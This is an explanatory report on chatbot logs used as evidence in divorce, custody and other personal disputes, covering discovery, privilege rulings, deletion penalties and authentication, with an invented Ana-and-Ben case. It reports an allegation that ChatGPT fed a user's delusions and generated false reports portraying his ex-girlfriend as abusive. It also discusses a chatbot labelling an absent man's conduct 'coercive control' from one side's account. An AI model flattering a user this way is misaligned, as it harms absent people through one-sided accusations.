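# Chatbot conversation logs as evidence in personal disputes, and how assistants should respond

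## Chatbot logs in personal disputes and the rules of evidence they meet

A chat log is the stored record of a conversation with a chatbot, including the user's messages, the replies, and data such as the time of each message. People now talk through their divorces, custody fights, quarrels with neighbours and troubles at work with general-purpose chatbots, or assistants, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Some of those logs end up in front of a judge. They resemble diaries, except that the chatbot replies to each entry. Most of what they contain is about someone who took no part in the conversation and usually doesn't know it happened.

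### How a log gets into a dispute

Most of these conversations begin as requests for practical help. Divorce lawyers around Washington, D.C., described this in Washingtonian's *More Couples Are Using AI to Handle Their Divorce* (2025). Jill Seiferth sees many people run messages to their ex through ChatGPT before sending them, and thinks this has done some good because the messages come out calmer. Sanford Ain said that a significant percentage of his firm's clients ask AI about grounds for divorce, custody and alimony, and that some have listed their assets and asked what a good settlement would be. These uses are innocent, but by the time a lawsuit starts, one party may have written months of text about their finances and their opinion of the other side.

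Cheryl New, another of the lawyers, told the magazine about a custody case in which such text did damage. The opposing parent began to write cooperative messages once litigation started, while remaining, by New's account, "quite vitriolic" in speech. New compared the older messages with the newer ones and argued that ChatGPT had plainly written the newer ones. She also used discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant material on request, to ask for anything the parent had printed. The parent had printed everything, including the original requests to ChatGPT, so nobody had to search a device or write to ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI. This is one lawyer's account of her own case, but any lawyer could make the same request.

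The Washington Post's *Your boss, tech companies and police can read your chatbot conversations* reports that an employer manages the company's ChatGPT or Claude account much as it manages email. An employee who uses that account to complain about a manager may therefore be putting the complaint directly into the employer's own records.

Futurism interviewed more than a dozen people who said that chatbots had played a key role in the end of a marriage or long relationship. Nearly all were in divorce proceedings, often with bitter custody battles. Some said their spouse had sent them page after page of ChatGPT-generated psychology, and several said their spouse had suddenly accused them of abuse. The reporters also read chat logs and court records, which makes the accounts more credible. But they sought out people with this story, and an abusive spouse would have every reason to describe an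 accusation as sudden. The interviews are decent evidence that people are using chatbot output in these disputes, but very weak evidence about how many of the accusations were false.

The commonly cited count of court cases involving chatbot logs comes from August 2026, when The Washington Post searched public records and local news stories and found 12 cases over two years that cited chatbot transcripts. TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026) summarises that review and adds that the real number is probably higher, because much of the evidence that parties and police collect never becomes public. For example, a good deal of the discovery material that parties exchange never enters the court file. A search of public records could also easily miss New's custody case, since she gave the magazine no names. TechSpot also reported that OpenAI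 disclosed data from more than 80 accounts in the second half of 2025, as requests from governments and police were rising, which suggests that the 12 cases are a small part of the total.

The 12 cases include a Florida stalking prosecution and a teenager's lawsuit against social media companies, so fewer than 12 are divorces or neighbour disputes. The count of 12 is a minimum, and nobody has the figures to turn it into a rate.

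### Three kinds of material

"AI evidence" is a loose term for several kinds of material, which raise different concerns for courts. One kind is the chat log, a record of what a user typed and what the chatbot replied. A party might offer a log to show what the user admitted, or only to show when she wrote it.

AI-generated text may also analyse or summarise other evidence. Seiferth suggests that her clients use AI to work through receipts and costs relevant to child support. A father might likewise upload two years of text messages and ask how many visits the mother cancelled. Because the receipts and messages exist independently of the chatbot, someone can check the summary against them, and a judge will want to know whether anyone did.

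An assistant can also draft a statement for a person to sign, such as a declaration for a court. By signing, she adopts the words as her own testimony. But the draft may include details she never saw or express certainty she didn't feel, and she may not notice because the prose reads smoothly.

Chatbot-drafted messages and the logs behind them can turn up together, as they did in New's case. ChatGPT had drafted the polite messages, and the log contained the requests that produced them. Read alone, the messages made the sender look like a cooperative parent. New could call them "a total sham" because she could compare them with the earlier messages, the spoken hostility and the log.

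### The rules in plain words

State courts hear most of these disputes. U.S. Courts' *Comparing Federal & State Courts* lists marriages, divorces and adoptions under the state systems, and an article from the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit says only state courts hear divorces and domestic relations matters. Each state has its own law of evidence, but Hawaii and 44 other states have codes patterned on the Federal Rules of Evidence of 1975, according to *Appendix A. History of the Rules of Evidence and Restyling Efforts*, a history of Hawaii's rules. These codes aren't exact copies. WomensLaw's *Rules of Evidence*, a guide for survivors of abuse, warns that each state may have different rules, and New York and Massachusetts don't compile theirs into one code. The federal rules are therefore a good guide to what a family judge will probably do, but a change to them doesn't bind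 that judge unless the state adopts it.

In a dispute between neighbours over a dog that barks at night, one of them may have complained to a chatbot all summer. Under Rule 401, in the House Judiciary Committee's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2025), her log is relevant if it has any tendency to make a fact that matters to the case more or less probable. This standard is very easy to meet, and a message from June about barking at two in the morning meets it. Rule 403 lets the judge exclude relevant material when dangers such as unfair prejudice or wasted time substantially outweigh its value as proof, which could matter if the log contains four hundred pages of complaints.

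The proponent, the party who offers the log, must also authenticate it by producing enough evidence to support a finding that the log is what she claims it is. Often the neighbour can do this by testifying that the conversation is hers. Authentication shows only that she typed the messages. If she offers them to prove that the dog barked, the hearsay rule applies.

Hearsay is a person's statement, made outside the current hearing, that a party offers as proof of what it asserts. If the neighbour testifies about the barking, the dog's owner can cross-examine her. If she instead offers her June message as proof of the barking, the owner has only a document to challenge, and the judge should refuse it unless one of the many exceptions applies. The same message isn't hearsay if she offers it only to show that she was already complaining in June. The rule also doesn't stop the dog's owner from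 using her messages against her, because a party's own statements aren't hearsay when the other side offers them.

The definition of hearsay covers only a person's assertions, and a chatbot isn't a person. In April 2026 Chief Justice Roberts (2026) sent Congress an amendment to the hearsay rule, due to take effect on 1 December 2026. It exempts any earlier statement by a witness that is inconsistent with her testimony, provided that she faces cross-examination about it. The older text exempted such statements only if they were made under penalty of perjury, at a hearing or in a deposition. People don't write to chatbots under oath, so the amendment gives federal litigants a new use for chat logs, mainly against witnesses who aren't parties.

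Courts also restrict who may draw conclusions. An ordinary witness needs personal knowledge of what she describes, and may give an opinion only if it rests on her own perception and needs no specialist training. She could probably say that a dog sounded distressed, but it would take an expert to say that the dog has separation anxiety. Rule 702 requires the party calling the expert to show that the opinion more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. These requirements assume a human witness. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2025) describes a draft Rule 707 on machine-generated evidence, which was then out for public comment.

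Discovery comes before any of these rulings and covers more, because a party can demand material that the judge may never admit. Reading that material may be enough to change what the other side will settle for. The main barrier is privilege, a legal right to keep certain communications, such as those with one's lawyer, out of a case however relevant they are. Work product, meaning material someone prepares for a lawsuit, has a similar protection. Neither was designed with chatbots in mind. After a federal ruling in February 2026, Dentons' *What Happens When You Ask AI About Your Divorce* warned family-law clients that a conversation with a public chatbot doesn't have the protection of a conversation with a lawyer.

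Civil cases usually require proof by a preponderance of the evidence, which means the judge must find a claim more than 50% likely to be true. A guide from Fairfax County, Virginia, for people seeking protective orders contrasts this with the criminal standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt, which it likens to being 95% sure. When a case depends on one former spouse's word against the other's, a single dated message can decide it, possibly against the person who wrote it.

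### Ana and Ben

In an invented case, Ana has been telling a chatbot about her former husband, Ben, for four months. Three lines of the log matter. Ana wrote Line A, "Ben was forty minutes late on 3 March and smelled of drink," and Line B, "I lost my temper and threw a plate." The chatbot wrote Line C, "This is a pattern of coercive control."

Coercive control is a course of conduct by which one person frightens, isolates or dominates a partner or relative, sometimes without physical violence. It is also a legal category in some places, including Massachusetts, where it is one of four forms of abuse. The state's guideline for judges, *209A Guideline 3:06*, defines it in part as a pattern of behaviour intended to threaten, isolate or control. A person seeking a protective order there can get a first hearing without the other party present, but she has to persuade the judge that she more likely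 than not faces a substantial and immediate risk of abuse. Line C expresses sympathy, but it also asserts a pattern and, at least under the Massachusetts definition, an intention. The chatbot has never heard from Ben, and of Ana's two lines only Line A describes anything he did, and that line covers a single day.

Suppose Ana and Ben are now in court over custody. The judge has to decide whether the printout is Ana's real log and whether it is complete. If Ana offers only Line A, can Ben insist that the judge read Line B too? Does Line A prove that Ben was late and had been drinking, or does Ana have to testify to that? Line B looks bad for Ana, but how much does one thrown plate reveal about her as a parent, and does it matter what happened just before? Nobody can put the chatbot under oath about Line C or ask it which of Ana's messages it relied on, so the judge must decide whether the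 line is evidence about Ben at all, or only evidence of what Ana had read by the time she went to a lawyer.

The assistant faces its own questions months earlier, when there may be no lawsuit and Ana may only be upset. When she types Line A, should it help her record the time and what she saw, separately from what she concluded? Should it mention that Ben's lawyer might one day read the conversation? If she later asks for a summary of the past four months, should it include the plate? Line C is the hardest, because a mistake in either direction could do harm. If Ben is dangerous, a heavily hedged reply could leave Ana without help she needs. If he isn't, the chatbot has given a serious accusation to someone who is about to go to court, and Ben had no chance to answer it. What can an assistant honestly tell Ana about Ben when everything it knows about him came from her?

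## How the other side obtains a conversation

Before a judge can rule on any part of Ana's log, Ben has to obtain it. The easiest ways to do that don't involve a court or the company that runs the chatbot.

### Shared and searched devices

If Ana left her account signed in on a tablet the family shares, Ben can open it and read all four months. But guessing her password may be a crime. The Fourth Amendment doesn't protect Ana from Ben, because it restricts searches by the government and he is a private person.

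Police generally need a warrant to search a phone unless the owner agrees. *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court* (Waldvogel and De Vynck, 2026), the article behind The Washington Post's count of 12 cases, describes a search made with the owner's consent. Police in Springfield, Missouri, suspected a student, Ryan Schaefer, of damaging 17 cars in a campus car park. They woke him in September 2025, and he let them search his phone. At about 3:47 a.m. on the night of the damage, he had asked ChatGPT what would happen if he had smashed up several cars, and he later added, "Is there any way they could know it was me". He pleaded guilty to felony property damage and got five years of probation. Michael Price of the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers told the reporters that most people consent when police ask to look through a phone, though he said they shouldn't.

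A party to a civil case may also volunteer a search and regret it. In Michigan, a company sued a tyre salesman who had left for a rival, alleging that he had solicited its customers. After several months of discovery, his lawyer offered a complete search of his devices as a show of openness. The search turned up a conversation, from after the lawsuit began, in which the salesman told ChatGPT that he had deleted an email from his Yahoo account a year earlier and asked whether Yahoo could still retrieve it, even under a court-ordered subpoena.

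The employer argued that the salesman had tampered with evidence, and that the conversation undermined his claim that he never electronically signed a noncompete agreement. In August 2026 the judge found "compelling evidence" that he had intentionally withheld information. She awarded the employer legal fees for the extra work he had caused, in an amount still to be set. The lawsuit continues, and the employer still has to prove its case, but it now has a written record of the salesman worrying about what it might find, which people rarely put in an email.

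### A discovery request to the user

Once there is a lawsuit, Ben's lawyer can send Ana a written request for every conversation about Ben, the marriage or the children. Under Federal Rule 34 and its state counterparts, a party must produce relevant material in her possession, custody or control. Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* (2026), an article for practising lawyers, argues that a user who can log in and export her history has control of it, even though the company stores it. Older rulings support this. In *Flagg v. City of Detroit* (2008), a federal court ordered the city to authorise the release of text messages that a pager company held. A Kansas court later compelled a litigant to let an email provider release stored emails.

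Ana can object that Ben's request is too broad if it covers irrelevant conversations, such as those about recipes. But her conduct as a parent is at issue in a custody dispute, so much of what she has typed about the household will be relevant.

In 2023, a teenager identified in court filings as R.K.C. sued Meta, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, alleging that their apps had caused years of social media addiction and mental health problems. In October 2024, when he was 14, he told ChatGPT that his father had said he would get a million-dollar settlement and had asked what would make him happy if that didn't. He asked the chatbot what his father meant. Lawyers for the companies put that message and other intimate conversations into the public record. They had an obvious reason to want the message, since the case was about the boy's happiness, but it also exposed a private remark by his father.

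By late July 2026 R.K.C. had settled with three of the companies and dropped his case against Meta, partly because his lawyers doubted he could get through a weeks-long trial. Mike Morgan, whose firm represented him, told Waldvogel and De Vynck that the logs had "no bearing" on how the case ended. This account comes from R.K.C.'s own side, and even if it's right, the conversations are now public.

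Published divorce or custody rulings on demands for chat logs are hard to find, but the demands may not be rare, because trial judges settle most discovery disputes in short, unpublished orders. In *AI chat history*, London (2026), a California divorce lawyer, reports an influx of cases at his firm in which AI plays some role. JD Supra's *Your Divorce Attorney Wants You to Stop Using ChatGPT* warns divorcing clients in North Carolina that the other side may be able to obtain their conversations, and Dentons gives similar advice. Both rely on the case of Bradley Heppner, a financial executive whom federal prosecutors charged with fraud. They are probably right that family judges will draw on that case, although a criminal case is an imperfect guide to a custody dispute.

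### A subpoena or warrant to the company

Ben may prefer to ask the company, particularly if he suspects Ana has deleted something. He would use a subpoena, a formal demand for documents that a lawyer can often issue without a judge reading it first. A 1986 federal statute may well block the subpoena.

The Stored Communications Act bars services that let people send and receive messages, and services that store or process data for the public, from revealing the contents of their customers' communications. The Act has exceptions for law enforcement and for the user's consent, but none for civil discovery. For that reason, a federal court in California held in *Crispin v. Christian Audigier, Inc.* (2010) that Facebook and MySpace couldn't disclose private messages in response to civil subpoenas. According to *Colorado Lawyer*, courts will probably treat OpenAI the same way, because ChatGPT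 both transmits messages and keeps a history of them.

Pfefferkorn (2026) argues in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that messages to a chatbot can be electronic communications even though only a computer is at the other end, because courts have treated traffic between browsers and websites that way for more than 20 years. Courts have also counted search terms as "contents", and a prompt looks very much like a search term. Pfefferkorn thinks the chatbot's reply is covered as well.

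This is a strong argument, but no court had squarely adopted it when Colorado Lawyer's article came out in mid-2026. *Old Doctrines, New Terrain*, the law firm Perkins Coie's account of a privacy conference, reports that even speakers who favoured protection admitted a court could decide otherwise because the Act's definitions are outdated.

In a California murder case, Adrian Pina, whom prosecutors accused of killing his brother, subpoenaed Snap and Meta for data. A state appeal court held in a 2024 opinion, available on the California Courts website, that the Act did not cover the two companies because they can access their customers' information and use it for their own business. A company that trains its models on customers' conversations seems to be in a similar position. The case then went to the California Supreme Court. Yamada's *TLPC Files Amicus Brief in a California Case With Global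 Privacy Implications* reports that the Wikimedia Foundation and others urged the judges there to reject the appeal court's reading. Ben's lawyer would have to check where the case stands before spending money on a subpoena.

California law matters even if Ana and Ben live in Ohio. Under rules it published in April, OpenAI (2026) accepts American civil requests for user data only if they come from, or pass through, a California court. Where the law allows, it tells the user before disclosing anything. It may also object if Ben hasn't first exhausted his efforts to get the data from Ana, so in practice he will often have to go back to her.

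Ana can fight the subpoena herself. In a New York business dispute, the plaintiffs subpoenaed OpenAI for the ChatGPT conversations that John Recchio, a defendant representing himself, had used to draft court papers, along with any that mentioned the plaintiffs or the case. In June, Fischer (2026) quashed the subpoena in *Assini v Hayward* because the conversations were Recchio's preparation for the lawsuit. She did not rely on the Stored Communications Act. The plaintiffs intend to appeal, according to The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* (2026).

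An absent person has had more success suing the company itself. A woman using the name Jane Doe sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had fed her former boyfriend's delusions and generated false clinical reports that portrayed her as abusive and dangerous. She said he sent the reports to her family, friends and colleagues. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to give the man's chat logs to her lawyers. OpenAI was the defendant in that case, so the order doesn't mean Ben could get Ana's log by subpoena in an ordinary custody case.

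Police have a clearer route, because the Act lets them obtain contents with a warrant. OpenAI requires a warrant or its equivalent before it gives user content to law enforcement. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, has a looser policy that also mentions subpoenas and court orders. Pfefferkorn describes a Homeland Security warrant to OpenAI and an FBI warrant to xAI, and reads them as signs that the federal government thinks it needs a warrant. She admits that the Homeland Security agent may have just copied a standard form.

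It is unsettled whether the Constitution also requires a warrant. Under an older rule, the third-party doctrine, people lose much of their Fourth Amendment protection for records they hand to a business. On 29 June 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*, the Supreme Court refused to apply that rule to phone location data. WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026) explains that the justices held, 6–3, that police conduct a search when they obtain such data from a company. The ruling helps chatbot users, because a conversation about one's marriage is surely at least as private as one's location. But the case concerned location data, and Pfefferkorn predicted before the decision that people would litigate for years over how it applies to AI. None of this restrains Ben, though it could matter to Ana if there were a criminal charge as well as the custody case.

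### Reports by the company

Sometimes the company sends the log to the police without being asked. OpenAI's software scans conversations for signs of danger and passes the ones it flags to human reviewers. The reviewers report a user to law enforcement if they see "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

In May 2026 the FBI told police in Palm Beach County, Florida, that OpenAI had reported such a user. According to a police affidavit, Darren Zhou had been telling ChatGPT since March that he planned to rape and murder his former girlfriend, and had described waiting by her car after volleyball practice to shoot her. Police used the information to identify the woman and then learned that Zhou had been sending her anonymous texts since the break-up. They charged him with stalking and making electronic threats, and treated the conversations as a sign that he meant what he had texted.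 He pleaded guilty in August. He was sentenced to eight years of probation and, according to The Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested*, two years of electronic monitoring.

The woman in that case couldn't find out what Zhou was typing, so a company that reads conversations and reports them is plainly good for someone in her position. But it is hard to judge from a log alone whether to report a user. OpenAI banned the account of the person accused of the February 2026 mass killing in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, but didn't tell the Canadian authorities, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised. In Jane Doe's case, Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* reports her allegation that the company deactivated the man's account, had a human team review it the next day, and restored it.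 OpenAI won't disclose how many users it has reported, so outsiders can't tell how often it reports people it shouldn't or fails to report people it should.

None of Ana's three lines comes close to meeting the threshold. "I lost my temper and threw a plate" describes something that already happened, not a plan to hurt anyone.

### Why Heppner's conversations weren't privileged

Prosecutors obtained Bradley Heppner's conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, by the first of these routes. When FBI agents arrested him in November 2025, they searched his home under a warrant and took his devices, which held about thirty-one documents recording the conversations. Heppner had written them after he received a grand jury subpoena and knew he was the target of the investigation. They set out what he might argue in his defence. His lawyers hadn't asked him to write them, but he later shared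 them with his lawyers, who claimed privilege.

Rakoff (2026) rejected the claim of lawyer-client privilege in *United States v. Heppner* in February. This privilege covers communications between a client and a lawyer that the client intends to keep confidential, and does, and that are made to get or give legal advice. Rakoff considered each requirement in turn.

Rakoff thought that the privilege claim failed simply because Claude isn't a lawyer. Some commentators had argued that typing into Claude is more like using an online word processor than talking to somebody, but he replied that using a word processor doesn't make a document privileged either. He added, quoting the law professor Ira Robbins, that every recognised privilege depends on "a trusting human relationship", such as one with a licensed professional who owes duties to the client.

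The exchanges weren't confidential either. In its privacy policy, Anthropic told users that it collected their inputs and Claude's outputs, used them for training, and might disclose personal data to third parties in connection with disputes, even without a subpoena. Heppner therefore had no reasonable expectation that the conversation would stay private.

Rakoff found the purpose of the exchanges harder to decide. Heppner said he was preparing to talk to his lawyers. But since they hadn't told him to use Claude, the question was whether he wanted legal advice from Claude itself, and Claude disclaims giving any. If they had, Rakoff wrote, Claude might arguably have counted as their agent, much as an outside expert can when helping a lawyer advise a client. Sending the documents to the lawyers afterwards made no difference, because a document that isn't privileged doesn't become privileged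 when a client forwards it.

The remaining claim was work product, which Rakoff read narrowly as protecting lawyers' thinking. Heppner had written the documents on his own initiative, and they didn't reflect his lawyers' strategy at the time, so the protection didn't apply. The trial ended in May with convictions for securities fraud and wire fraud, among other charges.

The confidentiality step is the weakest part of this reasoning. The National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG) notes in a May 2026 briefing that commentators including Jonah Perlin, a law professor at Georgetown, have questioned it. Search engines, virtual assistants and cloud storage have comparable terms of service. If such terms destroy confidentiality, a client who keeps notes for her lawyer in an online folder could lose her privilege too, and few lawyers would accept that. The first step is much harder to attack,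 because Heppner would not have been talking to a lawyer even if every conversation with Claude were secret.

### Warner and the rulings that followed it

On the day Rakoff announced his decision from the bench, a magistrate judge in Michigan appeared to reach the opposite conclusion. Sohyon Warner was suing her former employer's companies for discrimination. She had no lawyer and had used ChatGPT to help prepare her case. The companies demanded everything about her use of AI tools in the lawsuit.

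In *Warner v. Gilbarco, Inc*, Patti (2026) refused the companies' request for the chatbot material, first because they made it on 23 December, after discovery closed on 5 December, and had no good excuse. He also held that the material was work product. The federal civil rule protects what a party or her representative prepares for litigation, so a party representing herself can claim that protection. This second holding carries somewhat less weight as precedent because the late request was enough to decide the motion.

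The companies argued that Warner had waived work-product protection by typing her thoughts into ChatGPT. Patti rejected this because work-product protection is harder to waive than lawyer-client privilege. Telling almost any outsider usually waives the privilege, but waiving work-product protection requires disclosure to an opponent or in a way likely to reach one. He wrote that ChatGPT and similar programs are "tools, not persons", and that using one doesn't give a draft to an opponent.

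Above the Law's *The Heppner And Warner Rulings* (2026) argues, largely correctly, that the two decisions need not conflict. Heppner had lawyers but acted without them, while Warner represented herself. His was a criminal case in which agents already had the documents, and hers was a civil case with a written rule on what parties may demand from each other. But the judges do disagree, because Rakoff also rejected an earlier civil decision, *Shih v. Petal Card* (2021), which had protected a litigant's own preparation without requiring a lawyer to direct it. For civil cases, Patti's position is stronger because the rule he applied names the party as well as her representative.

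Most later civil rulings have gone his way. In March a federal court in Colorado held in *Morgan v. V2X* that a self-represented litigant can reasonably expect some privacy when he uses AI to prepare his case, even though he knows a company stores the conversation. Fischer adopted that reasoning when she quashed the subpoena for Recchio's records. A Texas court then expressly rejected Rakoff's view, according to Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026). The court still ordered the plaintiff to hand over all the discovery material he had shared with ChatGPT. A court may therefore protect a litigant's questions to a chatbot but still order her to hand over the documents she uploaded.

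### Ana with and without a lawyer

Suppose Ana has no lawyer, has filed for custody, and asks ChatGPT how to answer Ben's latest motion. In a court that follows *Warner*, Ben probably can't get that conversation, but he may be able to get most of the earlier ones. Work product covers material prepared for litigation, and Ana may only have been upset when she typed Line A. New York's test is especially strict and protects only material prepared solely in anticipation of litigation. So Ben is likely to obtain Line B, with its mention of the plate, wherever Ana lives. Even without the log, his lawyer can ask Ana under oath whether she threw a plate, because work product protects documents and not the facts in them.

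Suppose Ana then hires a lawyer but keeps talking to ChatGPT about the case without telling the lawyer. She is now closer to Heppner's position, and under Judge Rakoff's reasoning in his case, those conversations have no protection. Hiring a lawyer may have left her worse off on this point. Rakoff also held that even if Heppner had typed in privileged information from his lawyers, he waived the privilege by sharing it with Claude and Anthropic. So if Ana pastes in her lawyer's email and asks what it means, Ben may be able to demand the email.

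It seems the lawyer can remedy this by telling her, preferably in writing, which tool to use and for what. Rakoff said only that this might arguably work. NAAG adds that courts haven't settled what happens when a lawyer directs a client to a business version of a chatbot with stronger data protection. Family courts can also rule differently, since none of these decisions binds a state judge hearing a custody case in Ohio.

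Ana could lose protection for the log by using it herself. In two copyright cases against AI companies, *Tremblay v. OpenAI* and *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic*, judges protected the plaintiffs' unpublished prompts but not the ones they had put into their court papers. If Ana attaches a conversation to her petition, she should expect Ben to see at least that conversation and to argue that he should see more.

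### Keeping and deleting logs

By this point Ana may be tempted to delete everything. Whether she is allowed to depends on when she does it. A federal judge in Ohio explained, in a case summarised by the law firm Sidley, that a party must preserve information once she knows, or should know, that it may be relevant to future litigation. This duty can begin before anyone files a lawsuit. If Ana has asked a lawyer about custody, or Ben has threatened to take her to court, it has very probably begun.

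She can breach the duty to preserve her conversations by doing nothing. In the Ohio case, one party's phone deleted texts after 30 days, and he didn't try to save them until many were gone. Automatic deletion in a chatbot account creates the same problem. Colorado Lawyer advises lawyers to tell clients to export their prompts, the replies and the account settings. It also recommends opting out of data retention whenever possible. Opting out is sensible when no dispute is in sight, but dangerous for someone who already has to preserve her conversations.

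In federal court, Rule 37(e) sets the penalties for losing electronic evidence when a party failed to take reasonable steps to keep it and it cannot be restored or replaced. If the loss harmed the other side, the judge may order whatever is needed to cure the harm. The harshest penalties require a finding that the party intended to deprive the other side of the evidence. The judge may then presume that the lost material was unfavourable to that party, dismiss the party's case, or enter judgment against them. The U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware quoted this rule in *SA&H Alabama Holdings, LLC v. Last Minute Investments B Inc* (2026), where it granted part of a motion for penalties against an individual defendant. State courts have their own versions of the rule.

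Judges do impose the most severe of these penalties. Sidley's *April's Notable Cases and Events in E-Discovery* (2024) describes a plaintiff who intentionally deleted texts from her phone and coordinated with other witnesses to do the same. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of her case. Everlaw's *Spoliation of Text Messages and Mobile Data* identifies the case as *Jones v. Riot Hospitality*. Nothing suggests that a judge would treat deleting a chat log more leniently than deleting a text message.

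One court has already punished a lawyer for deleting chat logs. In *Miller v. Regions Bank*, an employment case in Alabama, a judge ordered the plaintiff's lawyer to hand over his entire ChatGPT history about the case. In his answer, reproduced by the legal publisher Mealey's, he said that his account "has been deleted" and that he had tried in good faith to recover it. Exterro's *Digital Cover-Up Triggers Career-Altering Sanctions for Deleting ChatGPT Account Logs* reports that the judge suspended him in May 2026 after concluding that he had deleted the logs to hide fake citations generated by AI. A lawyer owes the court more than Ana does, so she would be unlikely to face anything comparable for a careless deletion. She would be at greater risk if she deleted the log deliberately the week after Ben's lawyer asked for it.

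OpenAI may not have kept a copy of the conversation either. In May 2025 a judge in the copyright litigation against the company ordered it to preserve conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. The court had lifted that order by October 2025, according to Creative Collaboration's *Judge lifts order requiring OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT logs* (2025), although Colorado Lawyer still described it as in force a year after it was issued. In January 2026 a judge in the same litigation upheld an order for 20 million ChatGPT logs. National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) notes that those logs are de-identified, so they would be no use to Ben.

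### Should conversations with AI have their own privilege?

Sam Altman thinks conversations with AI should be privileged. He notes that society protects what people tell doctors and lawyers, and argues that people now bring the same sort of question to AI and deserve the same protection. The usual justification for a privilege is that people won't speak frankly without one, and that frank advice is worth the lost evidence. This argument has some merit. A woman trying to work out whether her husband is dangerous may ask a chatbot before she dares to ask a person, but she may not ask at all if she learns that he could read the conversation in a custody case. Discussing R.K.C., Morgan similarly points out that a fifteen-year-old may tell a chatbot things he wouldn't tell a therapist or a parent, with no idea that they could end up in an expert's report.

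In *Against an AI Privilege*, Robbins objects that the comparison with doctors and lawyers leaves out what makes them trustworthy. They owe duties to the people who confide in them and can lose their licences for breaking those duties. A chatbot has no licence, and the company behind it may be training on the conversation or, in OpenAI's case, is scanning it for threats. Altman's company would also benefit commercially if people felt free to tell ChatGPT more. That doesn't make him wrong, but it is a reason to want the argument from someone without that interest.

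The harm to other people seems to me the harder objection to answer. Every privilege keeps relevant evidence out of court, which is why judges read the existing ones narrowly. In a personal dispute, this often hurts the person who wasn't part of the conversation. A broad privilege could have kept the Michigan employer from learning about the deleted email, and Jane Doe from seeing the conversations that she says produced false reports about her. If Ana accuses Ben based on what she worked out with a chatbot, Ben has a fair claim to see how she got there. If she had written the same things in a paper diary, no privilege would have stopped him from asking for it.

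Laura Abelson, an evidence scholar at Southern Methodist University, told Waldvogel and De Vynck that without legislation it is "very unlikely" that any court will find these conversations privileged. Even a federal statute might not help Ana, because state law governs privilege in a state custody case.

A smaller reform would address much of what troubles people about R.K.C.'s case. Judges can already read disputed documents privately before deciding what the other side gets, as Patti did with two of the employer's internal reports in *Warner*. If family judges routinely did the same with chat logs, Ben would get the lines about himself and the children, and Ana would keep the rest private.

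## Proving that a log is genuine and getting past the hearsay rule

Suppose Ben has a copy of Ana's log, or Ana decides to use it herself. Whoever offers it as evidence has to show that the log is genuine, and then that the hearsay rule lets the judge rely on its contents.

### What a log leaves out

A log often lacks much of what shaped the chatbot's replies. The company gives the model instructions before the conversation starts, and users don't usually see them. Ana may have added standing instructions too, such as "be supportive and don't lecture me." Many chatbots also carry facts over from one conversation to the next, so a reply in June may draw on something she typed in March.

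Ana can also change the conversation. Chatbots commonly let a user edit and resend a message, or request a new reply to the same message, and the page then displays one version at a time. Suppose the chatbot first answered Line A with "One late evening doesn't tell us much," and Ana kept requesting new replies until it wrote Line C. Her printout would show Line A followed by Line C, and all of it would be real. Ben couldn't check whether she had done this by typing Line A into the same chatbot, because a model's answers vary and companies keep replacing the models.

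These gaps matter far more for Line C than for the lines Ana wrote. Still, the chatbot's questions can shape what a user types. If the chatbot asked "Had he been drinking?" just before Line A, it seems a little less likely that Ana noticed the smell of drink unprompted.

### Screenshots, links, exports and certified records

A screenshot is the easiest form of log to produce and to fake. Anyone can change the words on a web page in an ordinary browser in about a minute, without AI, and then capture the result. A screenshot may also omit earlier messages or the date.

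Some chatbots let a user share a conversation through a link to the company's own site. If Ana sends Ben such a link, the text comes from the company's computers, so she would find it much harder to alter. But she chooses which conversation to share, and she may be able to withdraw the link later, so Ben's lawyer should save a copy the day it arrives.

An account export is a file that the company generates at the user's request. It covers many more conversations and is more likely to include the time of each message. Depending on the product, it may also keep edited messages and discarded replies. Once Ana downloads it, though, she can open and change it like any other file. Ben could ask that she request the export while an expert watches. An examiner can also compute a hash, a number derived from the file's contents that changes if anyone alters a single character. It helps to compute the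 hash early, because it can only show that the file hasn't changed since then.

The chatbot company can provide the most formal proof that a log is genuine. Under Rule 902(13), a qualified person can certify in writing that an electronic system produced a record accurately, so no live witness is needed to authenticate it. Rule 902(14) allows the same for data copied from a device or file, and the certificate usually relies on a hash. The party offering the material must give the other side notice and a chance to inspect it.

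Such a certificate may not be enough to prove that a log is genuine. In *United States v. Browne* (2016), prosecutors had a certificate from Facebook for several chats, but a federal appeals court held that it wasn't enough because Facebook could confirm only that certain accounts had exchanged messages at certain times, not who had typed them. The prosecutors still succeeded, largely because people on the other end of the chats testified. OpenAI wouldn't know who typed the messages on Ana's account either. It is also hard to get anything from the company in a civil case, so a certified record is probably not worth pursuing in a custody dispute unless Ana denies that the account or the messages are hers.

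### Who typed it

Ana can authenticate the log with her own testimony, because the ordinary standard is low. Authenticating it is harder for Ben if she denies writing Line B. If she handed over the log in discovery, many courts will treat that as strong evidence that it is hers. His lawyer can also ask her about it under oath. If neither is enough, Rule 901 lets him rely on the log's contents and other distinctive features, together with the circumstances. For example, messages that mention the children's dentist appointment and misspell "definitely" the way Ana always does are probably hers.

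AI has weakened this last method. Ben has years of Ana's texts, and he could give them to a chatbot and ask for four months of messages in her style. He also knows about the dentist, so he could have the chatbot include that detail. Details that only Ana knew are better evidence than details they both knew, and account records are better than either.

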